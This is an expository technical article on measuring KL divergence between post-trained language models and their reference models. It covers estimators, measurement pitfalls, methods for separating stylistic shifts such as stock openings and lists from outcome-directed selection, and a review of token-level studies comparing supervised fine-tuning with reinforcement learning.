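# When a language model's divergence from its reference model reflects style rather than goal pursuit

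## What a large divergence from a reference model is taken to show

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training often follows. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts which one people prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks, for instance, whether the final answer to a maths problem is right.

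Researchers measure how far post-training has moved a model by comparing probability distributions. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these, as RLHF Book's *Definitions* sets out. A model therefore defines a distribution over responses to a given prompt. The trained model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the model it is compared with is the reference model, here usually the base model. The choice of reference changes the measured divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far reinforcement learning had moved their policies from the supervised fine-tuned model, so their figures leave out the changes made by supervised fine-tuning.

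### Divergence and entropy

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a prompt x, a policy π and a reference model ref, it is a sum over all responses y:

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ]

To estimate the divergence, researchers draw many responses from the policy, calculate how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7.

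The essay *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* offers a helpful gloss. Define the surprise of an event as minus the logarithm of its probability. The divergence is then the extra surprise, on average, for an observer who expected the reference model's responses and receives the policy's. Entropy is the average surprise for an observer who expects exactly the right distribution:

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) · ln π(y|x)

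It is zero when one response is certain and grows as the probability spreads out.

Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a fruit, and the reference model answers "apple" 50% of the time, "banana" 30% of the time and "cherry" 20% of the time.

| | Apple | Banana | Cherry | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
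| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| Always apple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always cherry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 | 0 |

For policy A, the sum is 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.20), which comes to 0.20. Policy B has a larger divergence than A but is exactly as varied as the reference model. The last two policies are equally rigid, but the one that answers cherry has more than twice the divergence of the other because the reference model seldom answered cherry.

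The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. If the samples came from the reference model instead, the policy that always answers "apple" would have an infinite divergence, because it gives "banana" zero probability.

No column of the table depends on which fruit is the better answer. The formula for KL divergence uses only two sets of probabilities and doesn't include a score for how good each answer is.

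### Why nats look like selection

People who train language models read the divergence as the amount of optimization a model has undergone. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* says that it "measures how much optimization we have done". In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls it the optimization distance spent.

The cleanest basis for this is best-of-n sampling. Draw n responses from the reference model, score each one, and keep the highest. Now describe every response by its percentile u, the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. It follows that best-of-n produces a response at percentile u with n · uⁿ⁻¹ times the reference model's probability, the ratio that *The Asymptotics of Language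 Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives in general form. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the responses that best-of-n keeps gives ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so:

KL(best-of-n ‖ ref) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For large n, the last term of the formula is close to 1, so a divergence of d nats corresponds to choosing the best of about e^(d+1) samples. Best-of-64 comes to 3.2 nats. Gao and colleagues put n = 1,000 at about 6 nats and n = 60,000 at about 10. Because the scale is logarithmic, a modest-looking number of nats means very strict selection.

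For years papers treated the formula for best-of-n divergence, ln n − (n−1)/n, as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is in general an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when n is small enough that the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is generally true for long free-form answers but not for multiple choice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions for exact equality: the score must have a continuous distribution, with no ties, and no two responses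 can share a score. Because the true divergence can't exceed the formula's value, a best-of-n policy at d nats must have used at least about e^(d+1) samples.

Different responses normally tie on reward in RLVR, where the checker may return only pass or fail. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. A policy that solves it every time diverges least from the base model if it keeps the base model's correct responses in their original proportions. That minimum divergence is −ln(1/100), or 4.6 nats. If the measured divergence on that prompt is 40 nats, about 35 of those nats were not needed to pass the check.

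A second mathematical reason for this reading applies to every policy, whatever method produced it. Mroueh proves that if the scores of the reference model's responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain in average score is at most σ · √(2 · KL). A large gain therefore requires a large divergence. For example, raising the average score by three standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 4.5 nats.

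The standard training objective is another reason to read a large divergence as goal pursuit. Reinforcement learning on preferences usually maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses with equal reward therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, and the policy diverges only in ways that affect the reward. If real training runs reached this solution, the divergence would be a good measure of how strongly the policy selects for reward.

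Training runs only approximately reach the optimum of an objective that penalizes divergence from a reference model, and many no longer aim for it. Lambert notes that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large language models built for tool use, contain no such penalty. Dropping it need not lead to unlimited drift, since he also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to end up near its starting point even without a penalty. But reward and divergence don't always rise together. In a run without the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, which he presents as healthy, the reward kept climbing while the divergence rose and then fluctuated.

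Experiments partly support this reading. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement, optimized policies against smaller models trained to imitate it, and plotted the large model's score against the policies' divergence. For best-of-n, a simple curve fitted to data up to n = 1,000 predicted the results up to n = 60,000. So within a single optimization method, the score can change predictably with divergence. Divergence is a poor basis for comparing different methods, because reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for comparable gains. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes to a policy increase divergence without increasing reward. A policy trained with reinforcement learning to a divergence of 10 nats is therefore not necessarily as selective as best-of-60,000, which has about the same divergence. OpenAI reports that on WebGPT, a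 model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

Practitioners also treat a very large divergence as a possible sign of a bug or a broken model, as Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook.

### An opening phrase worth 9.2 nats

The mathematical arguments all show that strong selection, or a large gain, requires a large divergence from the reference model. People want to infer the converse, that a large divergence means there was strong selection or a large gain, but there is a simple counterexample.

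Suppose the base model begins one response in 10,000 with "Certainly! Here is a clear answer to your question," and post-training produces a policy that begins every response this way. After the phrase, the policy continues exactly as the base model would after the same words. Suppose also that these continuations are, on average, no better or worse than the base model's ordinary answers.

OpenAI's post gives the general rule that if a policy samples from the base model until a response falls in some subset, and keeps that response, its divergence from the base model is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, every response the policy gives is exactly 10,000 times more likely under the policy than under the base model, so the divergence is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The rule holds whether the subset is "correct proofs" or "responses that start with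 Certainly".

On the best-of-n reading, a divergence of 9.2 nats is equivalent to choosing the best of 27,000 samples. If the score has no ties, the best of 27,000 beats a fresh response from the base model 27,000 times in 27,001. The policy with the opening phrase beats a fresh response half the time, as the base model would against itself. Mroueh's bound allows a gain of up to 4.3 standard deviations at this divergence. The actual gain is zero, which is consistent with the bound because it only sets a maximum.

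The example depends on the second supposition, which is open to doubt. In a base model's training text, courteous openings may tend to come before careful answers. If so, adding the phrase would improve what follows, and someone would have to measure that improvement separately, because the 9.2 nats would be the same either way.

It is also a mistake to take a small divergence as evidence that a policy isn't pursuing a goal. If a base model already picks strong moves when it continues the record of a chess master's game, a policy that copies it exactly plays just as well and has a divergence of zero. Divergence can at most measure the goal pursuit that post-training added, not how much the base model already had.

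### Style and selection, relative to a stated score

Calling the opening phrase "mere style" assumes some view of what counts as a result. That assumption should be explicit, so the definitions that follow start from a stated score, which is a rule that ranks responses by the outcome they bring about. The score could be whether a program passes its tests, or whether a customer's problem goes away.

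A style feature is a property of a response that can change without affecting the stated score of the response's outcome. Outcome-directed selection is a shift of probability towards responses because their outcomes have better stated scores.

The same feature can be style under one score and not under another. Bold headings around a correct proof are style if the score is a proof checker's verdict, but they may be part of the result if the score is how quickly a tired reader finds the key step. Length is similarly hard to classify. If the score is correctness, twenty lines of working that lead a model to the right answer are not style, but twenty lines of courtesies after the answer are. So nobody can say how much of a divergence is style until the score is named, and two people who name different scores can reach different answers about the same model and both be right.

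The word "because" in the second definition also matters, since a policy may have shifted towards responses that happen to have good results without the results having caused the shift. Suppose it recommends restarting the computer for every problem in a test set, and this fixes most of them and raises its score. Whether the policy selects for fixed computers depends on what it recommends when restarting would make matters worse.

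The same distinction clears up an ambiguity in the word "optimized", which can describe how a policy was trained or how it now behaves. Suppose the courteous phrase spread because a reward model scored it highly. The training process did optimize, since it compared responses and moved probability towards those with higher scores. The phrase was never style relative to the reward model's own score, because removing it would have lowered that score. This history leaves open whether the finished policy now steers towards results, which is a question about its behaviour. A policy can pick up the phrase under strong pressure from the reward model and then produce it on every prompt, including those where it does harm.

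A policy can diverge from its reference model because training rewarded a certain style, and the same policy can also choose its words for their effect on the reader. Evidence for one of these claims is often taken as evidence for the other. Showing that preference training rewarded confident-sounding prose explains where some of the divergence came from. Showing that the policy chooses its words for their effect requires evidence of what it does when that effect changes.

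Low entropy can similarly be mistaken for evidence of goal pursuit. A policy that always gives the same response has zero entropy, as does one that perfectly selects the highest-scoring response when a single response scores best. Post-training often lowers entropy a great deal. But two policies in the fruit table have zero entropy even though there was no reason to prefer the fruit that either one gives.

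Anyone interpreting a measured divergence needs to know how much of it style features account for at a given score, and whether a policy with very low entropy, which hardly varies its responses, should count as strongly optimized.

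## Measuring the divergence and splitting off the part due to style

To work out how much of a divergence is due to style, researchers first need a reliable measure of the total. The calculation is short enough that Lambert fits the code for it on one slide. But the result depends on several choices, and a careless one can add more nats than most style features do.

### From prompts to a number of nats

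1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the sampling settings.
2. Draw responses from the policy.
3. Run both models over each prompt and response, and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token the policy produced.
4. At each token, subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, and add up the differences over the whole response.
5. Average these sums over many responses to each prompt, and then over the prompts.

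Both models have to divide text into the same tokens, or the subtraction in step 4 has nothing to line up.

The result holds only for the prompts in step 1. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on one task after another. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can penalize divergence, but it measures this on prompts from the current task. In their experiments, the penalty did not stop the models from losing earlier skills, because the damaging drift was on prompts from the earlier tasks. They conclude that divergence on one set of prompts predicts divergence on another only when the two sets are similar. Divergence measured on maths problems may therefore be a poor guide to a model's divergence when it answers customers' emails.

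In step 2, the responses must come from the same distribution that step 3 scores. This requires sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and without top-k or top-p truncation. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely next tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an undated guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists top-k sampling as one cause of a negative measured divergence, although the true divergence can't be negative.

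For example, suppose the policy gives its most likely next token a probability of 40%, while the reference model gives the same token 60%. With k = 1, the sampler always picks that token, so the measured divergence is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41 nats. The true divergence is positive, but the sampler never draws the tokens that make it positive. A minimum response length causes a similar error because it blocks the end-of-response token until the response is long enough.

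### Why the token scores add up

Since the probability of a response y is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum:

ln [ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] = Σₜ ln [ π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

Here yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ is the text before it. Now average both sides over the policy's responses. The left side becomes the KL divergence. On the right, hold the earlier text fixed for a moment and average over the next token alone. The policy draws that token from its own next-token distribution, so the average log-ratio is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the earlier texts as well gives the chain rule:

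KL(π ‖ ref) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ ref(· | x, y₍<t₎) ) ]

E averages over texts written by the policy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give the rule in an equivalent form and count the end-of-response marker as a token, so a policy's tendency to stop earlier or later than the reference model also contributes to the total.

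For the opening phrase that adds 9.2 nats, suppose the base model starts one response in 100 with "Certainly", follows that word with an exclamation mark one time in ten, and then completes the phrase one time in ten. These three steps contribute 4.6, 2.3 and 2.3 nats, and the tokens after the phrase contribute nothing. "Certainly" accounts for half the divergence, and each later step adds less because the base model is more likely to continue the phrase than to start it.

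### Which direction, which length, whose text

Swapping the two models gives KL(ref ‖ π), which can be very different from KL(π ‖ ref). If a stock opening rises from 0.1% of responses to 99%, the change in its frequency alone contributes 6.8 nats to KL(π ‖ ref) and 4.6 to KL(ref ‖ π). At 100%, the first figure rises only to 6.9, while the second becomes infinite, as it does for the policy that always answers "apple".

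KL(π ‖ ref) is suited to measuring how post-training changed the policy's behaviour, and it also appears in the best-of-n formula and the usual training penalty. Research on forgetting often uses the opposite direction. Lambert cites *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal measured KL(ref ‖ π) on the new task's data and found that it predicted how much a model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. Published figures are not directly comparable if they use different directions.

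A total divergence of 12 nats over a 400-token response is only 0.03 nats per token. If the policy then learned to add 400 tokens that matched the base model's predictions exactly, the average would halve and the total would stay the same. The total is the one to compare with the best-of-n formula, because best-of-n selects whole responses. Luo and colleagues prove that the average reward of two policies can differ by at most the full range of the reward times √(H·d/2), where H is the response length in tokens and d is the mean divergence per token. The same per-token average therefore allows larger changes in reward when responses are longer. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound limits the change in a pass rate to 32 percentage points for 20-token responses, but places no limit on it for 200-token responses.

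Rules of thumb have the same problem. Hugging Face recommends keeping the divergence between 0 and 10, but its sample settings cap responses at 32 tokens, so the range is a poor guide for a model that writes 2,000-token answers.

There are also two ways to take the per-token average. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, another has 990, and each diverges by 5 nats in total. Dividing the total nats by the total tokens gives 0.01 nats per token. Averaging within each response first, and then across the two, gives about 0.25.

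When both models are scored on a fixed set of texts, such as human-written answers, the average log-ratio measures how much better the policy predicts those texts than the reference model does, not how far the two models diverge. It is negative if the policy predicts the texts worse. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* includes the same caution about a formula that can't go negative, saying that the result no longer estimates KL divergence in either direction when the tokens don't come from the policy. Comparing the full next-token distributions along a fixed text does give a true divergence at each position, but the policy might never have written that text, so the sum isn't the divergence between the two models' responses.

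### Estimators

Step 5 averages plain log-ratios. In a 2020 note, John Schulman discussed this estimator, now called k1, and two alternatives, k2 and k3. Here, r is the reference model's probability of a sampled response divided by the policy's.

| Estimator | Value for one response | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | None | Moderate to high; single values can be negative |
| k2 | ½ (ln r)² | Biased | Often lower than k1 |
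| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | None, if the policy can produce everything the reference model can | Low when the models are close, sometimes enormous when they aren't |
| Exact per-token KL | Sum over positions of the KL between full next-token distributions | None | Never higher than k1 |

The k3 estimator does badly on the kind of policy that post-training tends to produce, although it is never negative and many training libraries include it. When the stock opening rises from 0.1% to 99% of responses, the true divergence is 6.78 nats. For a response with the opening, k1 gives 6.90 and k3 gives 5.90. For a response without it, k1 gives −4.6 and k3 gives 94. Both estimators average to the true value over many responses, but in a sample of 50, there is a 60% chance that every response has the opening. In that case k3 is about 0.9 nats too low, while k1 is only 0.1 too high.

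Amini and colleagues saw this in practice with GPT-2, a small early language model that they trained to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The exact per-token version had the same average and a standard deviation of 0.11, which k1 would need about twice as many samples to match. k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its extreme values often came from negative reviews, which were likely under the reference model but rare under the policy.

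*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same failure with two normal distributions, whose divergence can be calculated exactly. The policy has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the reference has one of 1, so the true divergence is 1.13 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, k1 estimates ranged from 1.126 to 1.135, and k3 estimates from 0.66 to 0.98. For normal distributions, the variance of k3 is infinite unless the policy's variance is more than half the reference's. So k3 is least reliable when the policy is much narrower than its reference, as a low-entropy policy tends to be.

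By contrast, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe k3 as unbiased, with lower variance than k1. They apply it to individual tokens, whereas Amini and colleagues apply it to whole responses. The ratio for a whole response is the product of many token ratios, so it can be far more extreme. Shah and colleagues also have a different main concern, which is whether estimators give correct gradients during training. They find that an estimator that measures the divergence without bias can still give biased gradients.

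k1 is a safe default for measuring a finished policy's divergence, but calculating the exact per-token divergence is better if there is enough memory to hold both models' full distributions. Anyone who takes a divergence from a training log should check which estimator produced it, since GRPO typically uses k3.

### Chat markers and missing tokens

Chat models receive prompts wrapped in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. These markers may have appeared rarely or never in a base model's training data. Suppose the policy ends each response with an end-of-turn marker, and the base model gives that marker a probability of one in a million because it ends documents with a different one. That single token adds 13.8 nats to every response, even if both models are equally likely to stop there. Treating the two end markers as one event, by adding their probabilities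 under each model before taking the ratio, fixes this. Dropping the final token would also discard real differences in when the models stop.

Markers inside the prompt shouldn't enter the sum, and Liu and colleagues advise leaving out prompt and padding tokens. But the markers still affect the base model's predictions. After a string of unfamiliar symbols, the base model may give low probability to any sensible answer, which raises the policy's divergence on every early token of the response. One can instead give the base model the question as plain text, ending with a heading such as "Answer:". That changes the reference, so it is best to measure both ways. If the total is 40 nats with the markers and 25 without, 15 of the 40 depend on how the question was formatted for the base model.

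Truncated vocabularies cause a different error. People sometimes store only the 20 or so most likely tokens at each position, either to save memory or because a provider offers nothing more. A token that is likely under the policy may then be missing from the reference model's list. Treating its probability as zero makes the divergence infinite, and substituting a small number makes the result depend on that number. If the true probability is 0.1% and the substitute is 0.001%, the measurement is 11.5 nats instead of 6.9. Stock phrases are especially prone to this error because a phrase that the base model seldom uses is likely to be missing from the list. The k1 estimator avoids the problem because it needs only the probability of the token that the policy produced. If even that probability is unavailable, all the unlisted tokens can be merged into a single "other" category for both models.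 This gives a lower bound, since merging can only lower a divergence.

Some researchers want to compare the models as users meet them, with top-p truncation switched on. The policy may then choose a token that truncation has removed from the reference model's distribution altogether, and the KL divergence is infinite. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026), a token-level comparison of models before and after RLVR, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this reason. It takes the average m of the two next-token distributions and measures how far each lies from that average:

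JS = ½ · KL(π ‖ m) + ½ · KL(ref ‖ m)

Because m includes every token that either model might produce, JS is always finite. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. The team checked its results against estimates of the full distributions and found the same pattern.

Because of that ceiling, JS barely distinguishes large divergences from very large ones. If the policy always produces a token that the base model would choose one time in 100, JS is 0.67 and KL is 4.6 nats. If the base model would choose it one time in 10,000, JS rises only to 0.69, while KL doubles to 9.2 nats. JS values at successive tokens also don't add up to the JS of the whole response, since two values of 0.5 already sum to more than the maximum. JS is good for finding where two models differ, but calculating a total in nats, or splitting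 that total into parts, requires KL.

### Splitting off a style feature

Let S be a property that someone can read off a finished response, such as whether it contains a bulleted list. The response determines the value s of this property. So the probability of a response is the probability of its value of S, times the probability of the response among all those with that value:

π(y|x) = π(s|x) · π(y | x, s)

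The reference model's probability splits in the same way. Take the logarithm of the ratio, average over the policy's responses, and the divergence falls into two pieces:

KL(π ‖ ref) = KL( π(S) ‖ ref(S) ) + Σₛ π(s) · KL( π(y|s) ‖ ref(y|s) )

This is the token-by-token rule again, with S in place of the first token. The style part is the term that compares only how often each model uses the feature, provided that S is a style feature under the stated score. The remainder compares the policy's lists with the base model's lists, and the policy's list-free responses with the base model's, weighting each comparison by how often the policy writes that kind of response. KL divergence is never negative, so the remainder can't be negative and the style part can't exceed the total.

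The style part is also the smallest divergence that any policy could have while showing the feature this often. A policy reaches this minimum by changing how often it uses lists, while still writing responses with lists and responses without them just as the base model does.

If a style feature is either present or absent, and it appears in a fraction a of the policy's responses and a fraction b of the base model's, the style part of the divergence is a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]. Finding b requires responses from the base model, which weren't needed to find the total divergence. The labeler should apply the same rule to both models' responses, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one.

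The frequencies should also be measured separately for each prompt, or at least for each type of prompt. For example, suppose a base model uses a list half the time whatever the question, and a policy always uses one for recipes and never for anything else. If half the prompts ask for recipes, both models use lists in 50% of responses, so the pooled frequencies give a style part of zero, even though it is 0.69 nats for each prompt.

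### A 12-nat example

Suppose someone measures a total divergence of 12 nats and notices two changes. The share of responses with lists has risen from 5% to 95%, and the share with a stock opening has risen from 0.1% to 100%. Assume for simplicity that these frequencies are the same for every prompt and that neither feature affects the stated score.

For lists, the style part is 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95), or 2.65 nats. For the opening, it is ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. If the two features are independent, their parts add up to 9.6 nats, which leaves 2.4 nats, about a fifth of the total.

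The difference between 12 and 2.4 nats matters to anyone who uses divergence to measure how strongly responses were selected. By the best-of-n formula, 12 nats corresponds to picking the best of roughly 440,000 responses, and 2.4 nats to picking the best of about 30.

The policy uses the stock opening every time, so independence has to be assumed only for the base model. The calculation assumes that 5% of the few base-model responses with that opening contain lists, the same rate as in its other responses. That could easily be wrong, because text with a courteous opening might come mostly from help pages, which are full of lists, or mostly from letters, which have hardly any.

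| Base model's list rate after the stock opening | Lists, split off first | Lists, split off after the opening | Opening, split off first | Opening, split off after lists | Both together | Remainder of 12 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2.65 | 2.65 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 9.56 | 2.44 |
| 50% (help pages) | 2.65 | 0.49 | 6.91 | 4.75 | 7.40 | 4.60 |
| 1% (letters) | 2.65 | 4.18 | 6.91 | 8.43 | 11.08 | 0.92 |

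In the help-page case, the opening already makes lists ten times more likely in the base model, so if the opening is split off first, the further rise to 95% adds only 0.49 nats. If lists are split off first, they account for 2.65 nats, which leaves less for the opening. Neither order is more correct, and the order doesn't affect the combined figure for both features or the remainder.

Adding up the parts due to each style feature gives the wrong result when the features are related. In the help-page case the sum is 9.56 nats, but the two features together account for only 7.40. With enough overlapping features, such as lists, bold text, headings and length, the sum could exceed the total divergence. In the letter case the sum is too small, because the base model almost never combines the two features and the policy nearly always does.

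The clearest report gives the combined figure and the remainder. Anyone who needs a share for each feature can state the order they used or average over all possible orders. In the help-page case, the averages are 1.57 nats for lists and 5.83 nats for the opening, but this split is an accounting convention and doesn't show which feature caused the shared part.

### Rare features

The stock opening accounts for most of the 12 nats, and its base rate is the hardest number to measure. On average, one in a sample of 1,000 base-model responses will contain it, and there is a 37% chance that none will. The formula gives infinity if the opening never occurs in the sample, 6.9 nats if it occurs once, and 5.8 if it occurs three times. An estimate accurate to about a tenth of a nat needs around 100 occurrences, which means sampling about 100,000 responses.

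For an exact phrase at the start of a response, multiplying the base model's probabilities for its tokens gives the rate without sampling. For a feature that can appear in many forms, a count of zero still gives an upper limit on its rate. If none of 1,000 base-model responses has the feature, its true rate is probably below 0.3%, so a policy that always shows it has a style part of at least 5.8 nats.

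Combining many features makes the shortage worse. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, and most will not appear in a modest sample of base-model responses. In practice, a direct count works for a handful of features, chosen because they are common or changed a lot.

### What the remainder contains

Lists and the stock opening don't explain the remaining 2.4 nats of divergence. This remainder may include style features that nobody checked, such as more frequent use of certain words. It may also come from a policy that favours the base model's most likely wording, which a researcher can test by fitting a temperature to the base model. Errors from chat markers also add to the remainder, because they raise the total divergence without changing the feature frequencies.

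The same calculation works for any property of a response, so it can also split off the part of the divergence due to the outcome. Suppose the stated score is correctness, and the policy answers 60% of questions correctly while the base model answers 30% correctly. Treating correctness as S gives 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.7), or 0.19 nats. Doubling the share of correct answers therefore accounts for less than 2% of the 12-nat total. This improvement could leave almost all of the policy's 2.4-nat remainder unexplained, and a policy with the same remainder might not have improved.

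A small remainder doesn't rule out goal pursuit either. If the score measured whether readers found the answer, and the policy had learned to use lists only where they helped, lists wouldn't be a style feature. The formula would still give 2.65 nats for a rise in list use from 5% to 95%, so we need evidence about the score to decide whether those nats count as style.

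## How much of the shift falls on stylistic tokens

Researchers can measure how much of the divergence comes from lists or a stock opening only if they think of those features first. Because the divergence is a sum over tokens, they can instead find the positions where the trained model and its reference model disagree and look at the words there. Researchers who have done this often conclude that post-training mostly changes style, but they have generally counted positions rather than adding up the divergence in nats, and have judged style from lists of common words.

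### Chat models and their base models

The conclusion comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which looked for direct evidence that fine-tuning a base model for chat mainly teaches it what format to answer in. An earlier study, LIMA, had suggested this because fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced a capable chat model.

A chat model answered a question by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. At each position, the base model received the same question and the answer so far, and ranked the possible next tokens. A position counted as unshifted if the chat model's token came first in that ranking, marginal if it came second or third, and shifted if it came lower.

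"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. The base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three, leaving 7.8% outside the top three, which count as shifted. The paper also reports a range of 5–7% for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, which doesn't quite match, since the Llama 2 pair is one of the three. The trained models in the other two pairs, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

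Common shifted tokens included "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Most of the factual content was at unshifted positions. In one example, the base model ranked the answer's key word, "Chihuahua", first when given the preceding words. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

The percentages show that the two models usually agree on the next token, but not whether their disagreements are mostly about style. Lin and colleagues list the most frequent shifted tokens but never sorted the shifted tokens into stylistic and other tokens.

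A list of the most frequently shifted tokens tends to overstate the role of style, because answers to different questions share their discourse markers but not their content words. Suppose 1,000 shifted tokens consist of ten discourse markers that appear 30 times each and 700 content words that appear once each. The ten most frequent words would all be discourse markers, even though 70% of the shifted tokens are content words.

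The base model predicted "Chihuahua" after reading everything the chat model had written up to that point, so the prediction shows only that the base model can supply the fact when the preceding text sets it up. Testing whether it would have reached the same answer without that text requires letting it write its own response.

### Reinforcement learning shifts fewer positions

*Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves a model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged at most positions. The Qwen Pilot Team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions of it trained with RLVR, one using DAPO and the other using SimpleRL, a training recipe based on GRPO. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence from the base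 model at each position.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO doesn't penalize divergence from the reference model, and it lets each update raise a token's probability further, which may explain why it changed more positions. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions than either method.

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast using Lin and colleagues' ranking method. They trained models on reasoning problems derived from computer programs, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

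| Trained model | Token ranked first by the reference model | Ranked second or third | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning shifted more than 20 times as many positions as GRPO. A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate text from another source, while reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO change the probabilities of responses the model already produces. If a model has been through both, its divergence from the pretrained base model will reflect both kinds of change.

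Zhang and colleagues don't say which of their three starting models the percentages describe. One of the three, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had already been post-trained, so the percentages may not measure a shift from a pretrained base model.

A method that shifts fewer positions can still improve results more. On Qwen3-4B, one of the three starting models, supervised fine-tuning raised the average maths score from 64.2 to 65.0, while GRPO raised it to 69.0.

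Zhang and colleagues also found that the words that commonly shifted after supervised fine-tuning included "requested", "allowed" and "grid", which they take as a sign that the model had learned the surface style of its training data. After GRPO, they included "count", "sum" and "determined", which they take as a sign that its reasoning had changed. But this evidence comes from word clouds, and the words could be interpreted differently. "Grid" might name an object in the problem, and "count" might simply have replaced "number".

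A word's meaning is a poor guide to whether the models disagree about it. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" is among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, yet the two models barely differ at most of its occurrences. Both could happen because the second "the" in "the sum of the digits" is routine, whereas after "So", "the" may lead to "the answer is 12" and "let" to "let me check that". Whether a choice is stylistic depends on the alternatives at that point and what would follow from each.

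### Where in the response the shifts occur

Lin and colleagues found that the average KL divergence at each position fell over the course of the response. By the end, the base model's probability for the token the chat model chose could be close to 1.

With RLVR, the average divergence was also highest near the start and lower in the middle, but it rose slightly near the end. *Sparse but Critical* links the early peak to the choice of approach to the problem, and the later rise to the format of the answer and the choice to stop. Individual responses still had large shifts scattered throughout. Supervised fine-tuning also produced a peak near the start, but its divergence stayed elevated across the whole response.

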